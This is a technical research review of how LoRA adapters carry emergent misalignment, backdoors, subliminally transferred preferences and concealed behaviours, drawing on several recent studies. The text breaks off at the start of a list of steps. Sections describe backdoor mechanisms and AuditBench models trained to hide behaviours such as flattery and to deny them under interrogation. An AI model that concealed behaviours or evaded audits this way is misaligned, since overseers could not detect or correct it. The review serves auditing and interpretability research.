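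The datasets may instead be too alike for their agreement to mean much. GPT-4o generated all three advice datasets under a common system prompt that specified "subtle" misalignment, and in each dataset a user asks for advice and gets a harmful answer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment transfers well to a new subject when the task stays the same, but much less well to a new task. The three datasets cover different subjects (medicine, finance and sports) but share the task of giving advice.

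Li and colleagues tested the effect of format by rewriting datasets while keeping their content. In one case, a question about favourite music became a request to write a function that returns the answer. The directions for medical advice and for unpopular aesthetic preferences, both in conversational format, had a cosine of 0.80. The conversational medical direction had a cosine of 0.46 with its own code-format version and −0.12 with the code-format aesthetic version. In these comparisons, format affected similarity more than subject did. The rewriting also cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%, so the code-format directions may have been noisier if they came from fewer misaligned answers.

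The way the directions are computed can also make them more similar. Haseeb and Tahir trained three rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one for each advice dataset, and computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. Even three unrelated adapters would give fairly similar directions, because much of the difference in activations comes from the text. Computing the direction in the base model on the same answers would show how much of the difference comes from the text.

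They also ran a causal test with better controls. For each model, they found the five attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that contributed most to the direction, and three of the five were the same in all three models. Replacing the five heads' outputs with those of the base model reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. The answers remained coherent, and replacing any of ten random sets of heads from the same layers reduced misalignment less. The same replacement hardly changed the preference between aligned and misaligned answers in a model trained on good medical advice. The test used only nine prompts, and all three adapters had the same training seed, so the shared heads might partly reflect a shared starting point.

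Rao and colleagues raise a different objection, to earlier work that linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's vectors during training. They alternated between training on harmful and safe financial advice and found such turns throughout, with no consistent relation to the misalignment rate. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further harmful training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, harmful training made the model misaligned again.

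A shared representation in the base model and shared data could both contribute. The transplant and the return to general misalignment are hard to explain by format alone. However, they don't require a single direction common to all datasets, and the results with code make such a direction unlikely. Most of this evidence also comes from Qwen2.5 models. A stronger test would be to train rank-1 adapters with different seeds in another model family, on advice and code from different authors, and check whether removing one adapter's direction also reduces misalignment in the others.

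## Adapters that add nearly the same vector to every input

Some adapters, including ones with rank much higher than 1, add nearly the same vector whatever the text, although even a rank-1 adapter can vary the strength of its write direction from token to token. Such an adapter works like a bias, which is a constant that a layer adds to its output, so labels based on the adapter's strongest activations leave out most of what it does.

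### Learning a city from its distances

Some of the best-studied examples come from out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model uses a fact it had to piece together from its training data, with none of that data in the prompt. In one task, the training examples give distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and other cities. No example gives the city's real name, but after training the model can sometimes identify it as, say, Tokyo and answer questions about it.

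Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained adapters for Gemma 3 12B on this and three other tasks. In the function task, the model is trained on inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name and must later describe the function. In the risk task, it learns either to always choose the risky option or to always choose the safe one, and must later describe its own attitude to risk. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, an earlier account of the risk experiments, gives the example of a choice between a meme that is certain to get 100 likes and one that could get 1,000 or none. The fourth task adds a backdoor, so the model makes risky choices only when a trigger is present.

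On the three tasks without a backdoor, a rank-64 adapter on a single MLP matrix did at least as well as adapters on all the MLP layers, provided it was in the right layer. This made the adapter much easier to study.

### Comparing forty vectors

When an adapter changes only one matrix, its direct effect at each token is a single vector, the difference between the matrix's output with and without the adapter. Wang and colleagues recorded this vector at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. They skipped the earliest tokens, where the vectors were sometimes much longer. They then computed the cosine similarity for all 780 pairs of vectors. For the city, function and risk tasks, nearly all the cosines had an absolute value close to 1. They did not report cosines for the backdoor task.

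A rank-64 adapter can write in 64 independent directions, so its rank doesn't guarantee this result. Two unrelated vectors in a 64-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.1. The test would be useless for a rank-1 adapter, because every pair of outputs has an absolute cosine of exactly 1 whatever the adapter has learned.

High absolute cosines don't show that the adapter adds a constant vector. Suppose it adds 5b at one token, 0.1b at another and −3b at a third, where b is a fixed vector. Every pair of these has an absolute cosine of 1, although the adapter adds almost nothing at the second token and reverses direction at the third. Wang and colleagues conclude only that the adapter adds a vector along one direction, perhaps conditionally, which allows for this variation. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* describes a similar test on about 90 tokens of a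 passage about poetry, where the cosines were close to 1 everywhere except at the first token. Changes of sign are therefore unlikely, at least on that passage, but the strength could still vary. Comparing the lengths of the vectors would show whether it does.

### Replacing the adapter with one vector

Wang and colleagues tested whether a single vector is enough by scaling the 20 vectors from the training example to the same length, averaging them, and giving the result the adapter's average strength. Adding this vector in place of the adapter also produced out-of-context reasoning for the function 3x + 2, but less strongly and less consistently. They then trained a steering vector from scratch, without an adapter, and it did as well as the adapter or better on the three tasks without a backdoor.

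The averaged vector comes from the adapter, so its partial success is evidence of how the adapter works, whereas the trained vector's success shows only that some vector can produce the behaviour. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* reports a cosine of only about 0.5 between the two vectors in the risk task. In the function task, vectors from different training runs had low cosines with one another. The tokens closest to the averaged vector for safe choices included "cautious" and words for "reduction" in several languages, while those closest to the Tokyo vector were meaningless fragments.

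Wang and colleagues added the trained vectors for cities and functions only at the tokens of the codename, such as "City 12345", so the experimental setup determined when each vector was used. The averaged vector had no such restriction, which may partly explain why it did worse.

### How a constant vector can produce a backdoor

The backdoor task seems to require an adapter that responds to the trigger. Yet a steering vector that Wang and colleagues always added at the last token, with or without the trigger, chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the training format. (Neither this vector nor the adapter made the model report that it had a backdoor, so the task failed as a test of out-of-context reasoning.)

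Attention probably explains this. The model computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier token. The higher the dot product of the query and a key, the more attention the earlier token gets, and the more information the model copies from it. Suppose the last token's query is (1, 0), an ordinary token's key is (1, 0) and the trigger's key is (0, 3). The scores are 1 for the ordinary token and 0 for the trigger, which gives the trigger 27% of the attention. If the steering vector changes the query to (1, 1), the scores become 1 and 3, and the trigger gets 88%. In a prompt without the trigger, the ordinary token gets all the attention with either query, so the change makes no difference.

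A constant vector is enough to create the backdoor if the information copied from the trigger happens to favour risky choices. When Wang and colleagues restored the base model's queries at the last token in every layer, the trigger stopped working, which gives this explanation some support. They describe the evidence as preliminary, and it does not show what the model copies from the trigger.

So the vector can be constant while the behaviour is conditional. Whether the vector's direction is fixed also depends on which matrix is adapted. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (2026) proves for a simplified form of attention that a rank-1 update to the value or output matrix always shifts the residual stream along one fixed direction. A rank-1 update to the query or key matrix changes where the model attends, so the direction of the shift depends on the context.

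### The shared component in 18 models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, looked for a constant effect in a much larger collection. They trained rank-8 adapters on every linear projection of 18 language models, for 17 tasks in question answering and text classification. At the last token of each input x, they measured the change F(x) that the adapter caused in the residual stream after each layer. They then split it into the average over all inputs and a remainder:

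F(x) = F̄ + F̃(x).

The shared component is F̄, the average of F(x) over the inputs. Its share of the energy is its squared length divided by the average squared length of F(x). If an adapter changes three inputs by (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1), the shared component is (3, 0) and its share of the energy is 9/9.67, or 93%.

Across the 17 tasks and 18 models, the changes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.91 with the shared component, which accounted for 83% of the energy. Full fine-tuning gave almost the same figures, 0.90 and 81%, so the pattern is not specific to LoRA.

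The control, an untrained adapter with random weights, had a mean cosine of 0.84 with its own shared component. Since almost any adapter would score highly, a value of 0.91 is weak evidence that training produced a constant solution.

The direction of the shared component is better evidence. Gröger and colleagues also trained a "shift adapter", which only adds one constant vector per layer. Its effect had a mean cosine of 0.64 with the shared component of the LoRA adapter for the same task, compared with 0.06 for the random adapters. The shift adapters reached 74.6% accuracy and LoRA reached 74.5%, compared with 62.0% for the base models.

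Gröger and colleagues tested what the LoRA adapters themselves depended on by replacing each adapter's output with its average. In a second test, they subtracted that average from the output instead. The table gives the percentage of the adapter's improvement that remained, and includes nine simpler behaviours they tested in the same way.

| Trained behaviour | Example | Shared component only | Shared component removed |
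|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Science questions | 85 | 61 |
| Traits | Answering in French | 88 | 33 |
| Transformations | Returning the last word of the input | 92 | 57 |
| Maps | Replacing the first letter by a fixed code | 74 | 26 |

On the tasks, either the shared component or the remainder was enough on its own for most of the improvement. Two other ways of removing the shared component left 75% and 84% of the improvement, so these adapters could work with a constant vector but often didn't need one. The adapters for traits and maps depended on the shared component much more.

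On the tasks, every model except Mistral-7B kept more of the improvement with the shared component alone than without it. Mistral-7B kept 75% with the shared component alone and 78% without it. On the traits and transformations, its LoRA adapters kept only 47% with the shared component alone. But a shift adapter trained directly on Mistral-7B reached 97% of LoRA's improvement on the traits and 92% on the transformations. Adding a constant vector can evidently produce these behaviours in Mistral-7B, even though its LoRA adapters depend on more than a constant.

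The average also depends on which tokens it is taken over. Gröger and colleagues estimated it at the last token of the input and added it at every token. When they averaged over all the prompt tokens instead, the shared component kept only 70% of the improvement on the tasks, and removing it left 93%. An adapter can therefore add nearly the same vector at the end of every prompt without adding it throughout the prompt.

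On six tasks that required written answers, the adapters kept 83% of their improvement when active only on the input tokens and 12% when active only on the answer tokens. The model computes the first word of its answer while it processes the input, so the 83% includes the adapter's effect on that word. For a persona such as a pirate, the first few words often determined whether the rest of the answer stayed in character.

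### Outlier directions

The untrained adapters' high score makes sense given the inputs to a layer. Language-model activations often have a few outlier directions, along which values are much larger than along other directions and similar for most tokens. If a read direction overlaps even slightly with one of these, the adapter activation is almost constant across tokens.

Suppose the first number of the input is always about 100, and the second is high on medical text. The read direction is (0.1, 0.995, 0), which has length 1 and a cosine of only 0.1 with the outlier direction, (1, 0, 0).

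| Text | Input | From the outlier | From the rest | Adapter activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | (100, 2, 0) | 10.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Cooking | (101, 0, −2) | 10.1 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| Legal | (99, −1, 1) | 9.9 | −1.0 | 8.9 |

The adapter adds about 10 times its write direction to every input, and this shared component holds 98.5% of the energy. Replacing the adapter with a bias of 10.3 times the write direction would change its output by at most 16%. The adapter may still look like a medical detector, because medical text ranks highest and 99% of the read direction's squared length lies along the medical coordinate.

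The label can even describe the texts that the adapter affects least. With the read direction (−0.1, 0.995, 0), the activations are −8.0 for medical text, −10.1 for cooking text and −10.9 for legal text. Medical text still has the highest activation, but the adapter affects it least because −8.0 is the closest to zero.

A read direction doesn't need training to behave in this way. Write μ for the average input. For a random read direction, the squared activation that comes from μ averages |μ|²/d in a space of d dimensions, and the part that comes from the variation around μ averages the mean of |x − μ|² divided by d. The expected share of the constant part is therefore about

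|μ|² / (|μ|² + mean of |x − μ|²).

If one of 4,096 numbers is always 200 and the others vary around zero with a typical size of 1, the share is 40,000/44,095, or 91%. Any large average has the same effect, whether it comes from one outlier or many smaller steady components. If a task's prompts all end with the same formatting, their activations at the last token would also be more alike.

Results from Gröger and colleagues indirectly support this explanation. For the traits and transformations, they trained the same matrices without the rank limit, which gave updates with a median stable rank of 47. These updates could write strongly in dozens of directions, yet 95% of the energy of their output was in the shared component, so the constancy must come largely from the inputs. But neither they nor Wang and colleagues measured how far the read directions overlapped with outlier directions, so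 the cause in any particular adapter is still a guess. Subtracting the average input before ranking examples would be an easy improvement, because the ranking could then use the size of the deviation as well as its sign.

### Testing for a trigger

If an adapter's activation is almost constant, neither the inputs that activate it most strongly nor the cosines between its outputs can show whether the behaviour has a trigger. The small remaining variation could encode the trigger, or the base model's weights could detect the trigger, as they seem to in the backdoor task.

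The two interventions used by Gröger and colleagues can separate these possibilities. Both use each adapted matrix's average contribution, ΔWμ, computed on new prompts without the suspected trigger so that the average doesn't include part of the adapter's response to it. One intervention runs the model with only this constant, and the other with only the remainder, ΔW(x − μ), on matched prompts with and without the trigger. If the constant alone produces the behaviour only on the prompts with the trigger, the base model's weights supply the condition. If it produces the behaviour on all the prompts or on none, the condition depends on the part of the adapter that varies. As in other steering experiments, the comparison should include a random vector of the same length.

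Gröger and colleagues found that adapters trained for the same behaviour worked mainly as a constant at a later pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, but not at an earlier one. They trained the adapters on the model's public checkpoints to make it answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the full adapter produced 40 to 42 of them, but neither the constant nor the remainder produced any alone. After 105 billion tokens, the constant alone produced 37 to 40, while the remainder still produced none.

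Adding a constant vector is also not enough when the base model lacks information the task needs. In one test, the answer depended on the number of vowels in the input, and there were three possible answers. Shift adapters on two models got 36% and 37% right, close to chance, while rank-64 LoRA adapters got 52% and 55%. When LoRA adapters had memorised a table of 100 arbitrary entries, the shared component alone kept 76% of the improvement, but it kept only 14% when the table had 500 entries.

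*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* trained 20 adapters on Qwen1.5-14B with an objective that pushed the model towards new behaviours, and found that only five corresponded to a steering vector. However, it computed the vectors from average differences in activations, a method that can miss a constant vector that works. Gröger and colleagues compared such extracted vectors with trained ones on their nine behaviours, and the best extracted vectors averaged 0.17 on a scale where the trained ones averaged 0.68. Some of the other 15 adapters might therefore have matched a trained vector.

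## Subliminal learning and its dependence on rank and prompt tokens

A behaviour can also depend on part of the prompt that nobody meant as a trigger, such as the standard text at the start of every conversation. This happens in subliminal learning, where a model acquires a trait by training on another model's outputs, even though they are unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, with examples such as a preference for cats passed on through lists of numbers.

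Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning rises and falls with the adapter's rank and disappears under full fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the effect depends on training settings, but it doesn't show that the adapter has learned nothing or that only LoRA can produce the effect.

### Passing on a love of cats through numbers

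The experiment uses two copies of one chat model, a teacher and a student. The teacher gets a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. Researchers ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" and keep only the answers that consist of properly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune the student on these answers, without the cat prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" much more often than before.

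A toy model shows how this is possible. Suppose the model's internal state is two numbers, p and q. The score for writing a 7 is p + q, and the score for answering "cat" is 4p. The cat prompt raises p by 0.2, so the teacher writes slightly more 7s. The student can match this by raising either p or q by 0.2. Both changes fit the number lists equally well, but only raising p also raises the score for "cat", by 0.8. The optimiser, the learning rate or the rank can affect which change training produces.

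A different model would link numbers to animals differently, so the same lists should not have this effect on it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, using numbers from a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a preference for cats. In students that started as the same model, the rate of "cat" answers rose from 2.0% to an average of 67.7% over six seeds. In students of four other sizes from the same model family, it changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

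The links seem mostly accidental. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's weights before making the teacher and student from it. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times in a Llama model. If the effect relied on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it.

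### The effect at different ranks

Nief and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each animal, they generated six datasets of 10,000 examples with different random seeds, then trained students at ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. They asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained the animal's name. The table gives the percentages for four animals.

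| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 22.0 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 29.3 | 6.5 |

Each animal's rate roughly follows an inverted U as rank increases, peaking at a different rank. Nief and colleagues name rank 64 as the best for eagle, but their detailed results put the peak at 128. Dolphin showed no effect at any rank, and full fine-tuning produced no effect for any of these animals.

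Each figure in the table is based on 30,000 answers but only six datasets, and the results varied much more with the dataset seed than with the training seed. Retraining on the same list of numbers would therefore make the effect look more stable than it is.

The comparison with the model before training is also misleading. At rank 2, the wolf students answered "wolf" only 1.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training, so fine-tuning can change animal preferences without passing on the teacher's. A forum post, *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, recommends training one student on numbers from a neutral teacher and testing every student on every trait. It then fits the scores with

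Yᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + tⱼ + γ[i = j] + noise,

where Yᵢⱼ is the change in student i's score on trait j, μ is the overall average, sᵢ is a shift in everything student i does, and tⱼ is a shift towards trait j in all students. The bracket is 1 when the student's own teacher had the trait and 0 otherwise. If every student drifts towards wolves, tⱼ absorbs the change, and only γ counts as transfer. The design also makes it harder to report only the animals that worked.

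### Rank and update size

A rank sweep is a useful control because a pattern found at one rank may be absent at another, but this sweep also changed the size of the first weight update. Nief and colleagues set α = r, which fixes the scaling factor at 1, and list a single learning rate of 0.0002. With Adam, these settings make the first update grow in proportion to the rank, so it should be about 32 times as large at rank 256 as at rank 8.

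The low-rank students may therefore have trained too weakly and the high-rank ones too strongly, which could produce an inverted U even if rank had little effect. Blank and colleagues also used rank 8 for their cat experiment on the same model, but with a scaling factor of 4, half the learning rate and two passes over the data instead of three. They measured a rate of 67.7%, compared with 39.0% here, though the datasets differed too.

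*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) cites a more direct test by Feng (2026), who found subliminal learning at every LoRA rank after tuning the learning rate and dataset size for each one. If that result holds up, the inverted U reflects a particular set of training settings and is weak evidence of how much an adapter of a given rank can learn.

One of Nief and colleagues' own results also suggests that low-rank adapters have enough capacity to carry some preference for owls. Rank-1 students chose "owl" 0.6% of the time when they were trained and evaluated with the standard Qwen system prompt, but 22.4% of the time when the same text was at the start of the user's message during training and in the system prompt during evaluation.

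### When the system prompt changes

The standard system prompt describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues compared it with an empty system prompt and with one that replaces Qwen and Alibaba Cloud with ChatGPT and OpenAI. All the students below are Qwen models trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and the figures are the percentage of answers that were "wolf".

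| Prompt in training | Prompt in evaluation | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | Empty | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT | Empty | 11.9 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| Empty | Empty | 13.1 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

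At rank 32, removing the Qwen prompt reduced "wolf" answers from 50.4% to 12.9%. Students trained with the ChatGPT prompt answered "wolf" 13.0% of the time when the evaluation prompt was empty. The 12.9% is therefore probably how often such a student chooses "wolf" without a system prompt, not a remnant of the transferred preference, so each evaluation prompt needs its own baseline.

The 97.9% figure comes from Qwen with a prompt that calls it ChatGPT, not from an OpenAI model. It is also unusually high. With the same prompt in training and evaluation, cat and owl students never exceeded 1.5%, and eagle students never exceeded 12.6%. Calling the model Claude raised the peak to 75.8% for wolf and 41.9% for owl, but almost eliminated the effect for cat.

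Nief and colleagues suggest that prompts naming an entity, such as Qwen, work better than prompts without one, but their results are mixed. The instruction "You are helpful" produced little transfer, while a few sentences of nonsense about ceiling fans and carburettors produced peaks of 46.2% for eagle and 22.0% for owl. A prompt may not need to name an entity if it is long or distinctive.

An auditor who tested the rank-32 wolf student without a system prompt could easily miss its preference. The adapter is the same with or without the prompt, so a student that doesn't show the trait in one test may still have learned it. Counting only exact matches can also miss some learning, since students of teachers with a wolf preference often answered "wolverine".

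### Switching the adapter on at chosen tokens

Nief and colleagues located the effect by switching the adapter on and off for individual tokens while the model wrote its answer. If xₜ is the input to a layer at token t, the layer's output becomes

W₀xₜ + mₜ(α/r)BAxₜ,

where mₜ is 1 at the chosen tokens and 0 elsewhere. At a token with mₜ = 0, the layer uses only its original weights. Later tokens can still use what the adapter added earlier, through attention.

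Cat and eagle students kept most of the effect when the adapter was on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and little of it when the adapter was on everywhere except "Qwen". The second test shows that this one word matters more than all the other tokens together. But Nief and colleagues point out that some smaller set of the other tokens might also produce the effect, if the adapter's contributions at different tokens interfere with one another.

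They narrowed the effect further to the MLP layers in the first half of the model. In another test, they took the outputs of these layers' down projections from a student with the Qwen prompt and inserted them into the original model, which had a ChatGPT prompt and no adapter. This produced the animal preference. The insertion worked at many token positions, but not at the last token before the answer, so later attention layers probably have to process the signal first.

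The adapter adds exactly the same vectors at the word "Qwen" in every conversation, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, and the system prompt always comes first. This is a stricter version of the near-constant outputs in the previous section, limited to one place in the prompt. It helps explain why changing the prompt matters so much, since the read directions then receive different inputs.

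Labels based on the strongest activations could fail badly here. If the part of the adapter responsible for the preference is most active at "Qwen", its top examples might be 64 copies of the same system prompt. The label would then accurately describe that prompt without mentioning wolves.

Even when the system prompt is empty, a conversation contains the chat template, a fixed format with special markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Nief and colleagues report subliminal learning for owl and wolf in this setting, and find that the adapter is needed mainly at these markers. They could restore the effect by switching the adapter on only at the markers, and remove it by switching the adapter off only there. However, the effect in their main comparison was small. Wolf reached 19.9%, about 7 points more than in students trained with other prompts, and owl stayed below 2%.

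They also trained and evaluated students without a chat template, placing the system prompt's text directly before the numbers, and subliminal learning disappeared. A useful control for any chat adapter would therefore be to change or remove the template and check whether the behaviour and the pattern in the weights both remain.

### The first singular vector

Nief and colleagues also computed the SVD of BA and kept only the component with the largest singular value. At ranks below 64, this component recovered most of the effect for every animal they tested, even though the singular values did not drop sharply after the first. The stable rank could therefore be well above 1 even when one component was enough for the behaviour.

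Removing the first component would test whether the remaining ones are also sufficient. Rescaling the second component to the first's strength and testing it alone would show whether the first matters because of its direction or only because of its size.

### Whether subliminal learning needs LoRA

The best support for the claim in the title comes from full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer from prompted teachers to fully fine-tuned students on three models. But the results change when the teacher gets its trait from a steering vector instead of a system prompt.

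| Experiment | Teacher's trait comes from | Result with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer on three models |
| Blank and colleagues | Steering vector | Transfer, weaker than with LoRA |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector | Transfer on four models |

Morgulis and Hewitt trained their steering vectors to make the target answers as likely as possible, then used the highest steering strength at which the teacher still wrote valid number lists. Their teachers probably left a clearer signal in the numbers than a prompted teacher does. They also trained control students on numbers from an unsteered teacher, so ordinary drift is unlikely to explain the effect. The results show that LoRA isn't necessary for subliminal learning in general, though it may be necessary, or at least very helpful,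 when the teacher has only a system prompt.

Cloud and colleagues had already found a form of the effect in a small image classifier, using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent instead of LoRA. Their student learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits by imitating three of its teacher's outputs that were unrelated to the digit classes. This form of the effect may involve a different mechanism, because Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it by training only the classifier's constant terms.

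The choice of training settings may partly explain the failures with prompted teachers. If Nief and colleagues also used their listed learning rate for full fine-tuning, it was 20 times the rate Blank and colleagues used for full fine-tuning on steered data. Nief and colleagues also saw almost no subliminal learning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas Hadley and Gultepe found nearly 100% transfer in the same model. Hadley and Gultepe also used LoRA and prompted teachers, but they had 30,000 examples per animal and searched for good training settings. Running full fine-tuning after a similar search would test the title's claim more fairly.

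Results also conflict on whether transfer depends on the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent, even after matching its final training loss to Adam's. Nief and colleagues did find transfer with it, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this using those settings. Cloud and colleagues got reliable transfer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, but OpenAI has not disclosed its training method, so this result doesn't show whether LoRA is necessary.

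The wolf preference is a real change in behaviour, and removing the adapter removes it, so "artifact" is too strong if it means that nothing was learned. LoRA's settings help determine whether the student acquires the preference, just as they affect many other things a model learns. The preference would be an artifact in the sense used here only if someone mistook it for evidence of something else, such as wolf-related content in the training data.

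### Whether the student learns a steering vector

Blank and colleagues propose that the cat prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. They compared the average change in the teacher's activations caused by the prompt with the change in the student's activations caused by fine-tuning. The two were closely aligned, while for students trained on neutral numbers the cosine similarity with the teacher's vector was only about 0.1. Resetting the student's activations along its learned direction to their original values removed more than half of the preference.

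The strength of this vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. Across 16 animals, steering success and subliminal learning had a correlation of 0.752. Raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs failed on both measures. The peacock trait could be steered but did not transfer after two passes over the data. It did transfer after ten, which is another reason not to take one failed training run as proof that a trait can't be learned.

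Hadley and Gultepe dispute this account for prompted teachers. When the teacher was steered with a vector, the student's adapter changed the activations in nearly the same direction as that vector, most clearly at the layer where the teacher was steered. When the teacher was prompted instead, they found no such match, although the preference transferred at least as well. The words closest to the adapter's average change were mostly the animal's name for students of steered teachers, but included "loneliness", "infants" and "Question" for students of prompted teachers.

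The two groups measured different things, which may explain much of their disagreement. Blank and colleagues took their vectors from the marker that opens the assistant's turn and compared the student with the effect of the actual cat prompt. Hadley and Gultepe averaged over the numbers in the answer and compared the student with a vector from requests to describe an animal. If the adapter acts mainly at prompt and template tokens, as Nief and colleagues found, an average over the answer could miss its main effect. Running both measurements on the same students would show whether the difference in method explains the disagreement.

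### A rank sweep for emergent misalignment

In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025), of the research organisation FAR.AI, used a rank sweep to study emergent misalignment. He hypothesised that LoRA has too little freedom to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so it strengthens a general "persona" that already favours such code. He predicted little misalignment at very low ranks, where the adapter can hardly learn anything, or at very high ranks, where it can learn the skill directly.

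He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. The loss on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose, but average misalignment peaked around rank 50 and then declined. This matches the prediction, and the steady fall in loss makes it unlikely that the high-rank models had failed to learn the task.

The evidence is weak, though, as Cundy acknowledges. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one asking for a wish and the other for a way to make a quick buck. Other questions had different patterns. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, which his hypothesis doesn't explain if it treats LoRA's limits as the only cause.

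Part of the decline could come from the scoring. Models with a lower loss more often answered ordinary questions with code, which usually gets a coherence score too low to count as misaligned. If a third of the answers turned into code, an underlying misalignment rate of 3% would be measured as 2%. Cundy also had to store the model's weights at lower precision for ranks above 192, so those runs differed from the others in more than rank.

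Memory limits prevented him from testing full fine-tuning, which would have been the most informative comparison. Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned medical model was also misaligned, so emergent misalignment doesn't require LoRA, at least with that kind of data. A better test of the persona hypothesis would be to train on insecure code with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, tune the learning rate for each rank, and compare models that have reached the same loss.

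## Cutting adapters to their largest singular component on AuditBench

In the subliminal-learning experiments, an adapter's first singular component alone was often enough to produce most of the animal preference. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, apply the same truncation to models that have learned to conceal a behaviour. Their method, SVD rank truncation, keeps only the first component of every weight update, in the hope of removing the concealment while preserving the behaviour.

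Cutting adapters to their largest singular component worked very well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it, and badly on models that had learned it from example conversations. This makes the method promising for some audits, but the results are much weaker evidence of where an adapter stores a behaviour, because simpler explanations also fit them.

### How AuditBench models learn to hide a behaviour

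*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models trained for testing auditing methods. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The base model is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which plays a fictional model called PRISM-4. There are also Qwen 3 14B versions.

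A rank-64 adapter is trained on the behaviour in one of two ways. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Transcript distillation uses 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The transcripts contain examples of the behaviour but, unlike the documents, don't describe it in words.

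Many of these models confessed their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues froze the first adapter, trained a second one against confession, and added the two. The training data came from interrogations in which a language model playing PRISM-4 had confessed, with the confessions rewritten. Half of the models were trained only to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half were trained with KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. Both kinds of training included 1,000 conversations that show the behaviour, so the second adapter contains more than concealment.

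The first KTO models also sometimes continued their answers by writing the user's next message, an unintended effect of their training data. In an average of 11.2% of their training pairs, the target was a user's message instead of an answer. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data and retrained the models. Anyone analysing the faulty adapters could have mistaken traces of this bug for part of the concealment.

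### From a full adapter to fifteen answers

Suppose a weight update has singular values 6, 3 and 2. Its size, or Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(36 + 9 + 4) = 7.

Truncation leaves a matrix of size 6, or 86% of the original. In general, the remaining share is 1 divided by the square root of the stable rank, and the stable rank here is 49/36. By a standard theorem, no other rank-1 matrix keeps more of the squared size. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) uses this theorem to bound how much of a full fine-tuning update any LoRA adapter could capture.

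Naphade and colleagues first observed that most updates in a document-trained Qwen adapter had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so truncating them to their largest singular component would keep at least 71% of their size. Updates in transcript-trained adapters were less concentrated in one component. However, a low stable rank does not indicate a hidden behaviour. *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) examined 684 modules from 26 public adapters and found that the effective rank was usually far below the nominal rank.

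The experiment then had four steps:

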